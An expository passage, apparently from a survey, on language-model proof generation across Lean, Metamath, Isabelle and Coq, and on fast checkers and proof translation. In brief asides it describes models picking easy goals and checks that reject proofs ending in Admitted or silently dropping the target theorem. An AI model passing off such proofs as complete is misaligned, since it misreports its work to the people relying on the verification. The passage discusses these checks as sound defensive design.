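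Specialised tools can greatly raise the success rate. *AIProver* (2026) presents a system that turns research mathematics into Lean. When the coding agent Claude Code passed its Lean work to this system, its score on the benchmark rose from 41.9% to 79.8%. On its own, AIProver reached 94.8% for output that compiles but 36.7% for full proofs. A gate that accepted anything that compiles would therefore let through many unfinished proofs.

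Metamath had an early lead in proving with language models. *LAMP* (2026) traces this work back to GPT-f, which suggested one Metamath step at a time while a search program chose which suggestion to pursue. A later system, HyperTree Proof Search, learned from its own attempts and did well in both Metamath and Lean. Recent language-model provers for Metamath are hard to find.

Other research still uses set.mm. *Generating Theorems by Generating Proof Structures (Extended Version)* (2026) describes programs that generate theorems from the axioms without a goal, by working through possible proofs level by level. The benchmark is 1,374 theorems from set.mm, and a good program should find many of them without producing too much else. Metamath is convenient for such experiments because it has only one kind of proof step, but the experiments are a long way from research mathematics.

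The clearest example for HOL Light is also old, the machine-learning prover that Bansal and colleagues trained in 2019. Isabelle and Coq have newer results. *Munkres' General Topology Autoformalized in Isabelle/HOL* (2026) covers all 39 sections of the textbook that Urban used. A language model wrote 85,472 lines with 806 formal results in 24 active days and left no gaps in the proofs. It first wrote statements with placeholders for the proofs, then used Sledgehammer on many of them at once. About 83% of the interaction ran without a person. People stepped in mainly when the model piled up tactics or picked the easy goals.

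In *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026), an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 also wrote pen-and-paper proofs about an algorithm, and human experts reviewed the proofs over several rounds. Such review is slow and expensive, and a formal proof would remove the need for most of it.

For Coq, *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) describes Aria, which runs a general coding agent under automatic checks. One check stops tactics that never finish. Another rejects proofs that end with Admitted, Coq's command for accepting a theorem without proof, or that silently drop the theorem they should prove. Coq's kernel then checks the remaining proofs, and the agent tries again if anything fails. The paper reports that Aria proved every theorem in some of the hardest existing developments in separation logic, a logic for verifying programs that share memory. Aria ran on three bodies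 of proofs in Coq and one in Lean.

General coding agents therefore seem able to work in several proof systems, which weakens the argument for Lean based on its larger library. The best evidence is Urban's project, in which a model wrote proofs for Megalodon, a little-used checker by Chad Brown whose core library covers basic set theory and numbers. The model worked in a long-running loop, using the checker's output to correct what it had written. Urban asks only for a "reasonably fast" checker and expects the choice of proof assistant to matter little.

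General topology suits this well because the textbook builds most of what it needs from set theory. A project like OpenAI's needs a lot of analysis that Mathlib already has. With a small library, the model would first have to write that analysis itself. At Urban's price this might cost less than it sounds, but nobody has shown that the price holds for research-level material.

Isabelle's automation may also have saved work. The complete Isabelle version has a little over half as many lines as Urban's partial one. The two projects made different choices about definitions and layout, so the line counts are only a rough guide.

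### Writing in one system and checking in another

In a mixed design, the producer writes the proof in a system with a large library and good tactics, then exports it, and the gate checks it with a small, fast program. Lean's exports already allow this. The producer can use any tactic in Lean, and the gate can run nano-lean without having Lean installed. The checker still has to implement all of Lean's logic, including the nested types that have caused many mistakes.

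A further step is to translate the proof into a simpler logic, such as Metamath's or Metamath Zero's. The translator can be large and full of bugs, because the checker will reject any faulty proof it produces. But it must translate the statement correctly, since a valid proof of a mistranslated theorem passes every check. Somebody has to read the statement in the simpler system as well, or write it there in the first place. Rute points out that Metamath Zero is also designed to compare a proof with a separate reference statement.

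Results so far depend on how well the system that produces the proofs matches the one that checks them. Carneiro's MM1 compiler turns tactic proofs into files that Metamath Zero's verifier checks almost instantly, but he designed the two for each other. Dedukti and Coq take longer to check translated proofs from HOL Light's base library than HOL Light takes to replay the original scripts.

Lean and Coq proofs would be harder to translate, because they leave out calculations that a Metamath proof has to contain. A translator would have to run the kernel's equality tests and write down every step. This may be manageable for most proofs, since nano-lean's steady speed on ordinary libraries suggests that those libraries contain few long calculations. But for a proof like that of the four-colour theorem, the file could become too large to use.

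Joachim Breitner's translation of inductive types is a smaller change that simplifies only the most error-prone part of the logic. The arena lists a checker called ind-models, which appears from its name to use this method. It takes 36.0 minutes on Mathlib, 7% longer than the official checker, and accepts none of the invalid proofs. If it does use this method, removing the complicated types adds very little checking time.

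Whether a full translation saves time depends on how often people check the result. Suppose that translating one submission takes ten minutes of processor time and that checking the translation takes almost none. The translation would then save time from the sixth check onward compared with the official checker, which takes 111 seconds per check, and from the 97th compared with nano-lean, which takes 6.2 seconds.
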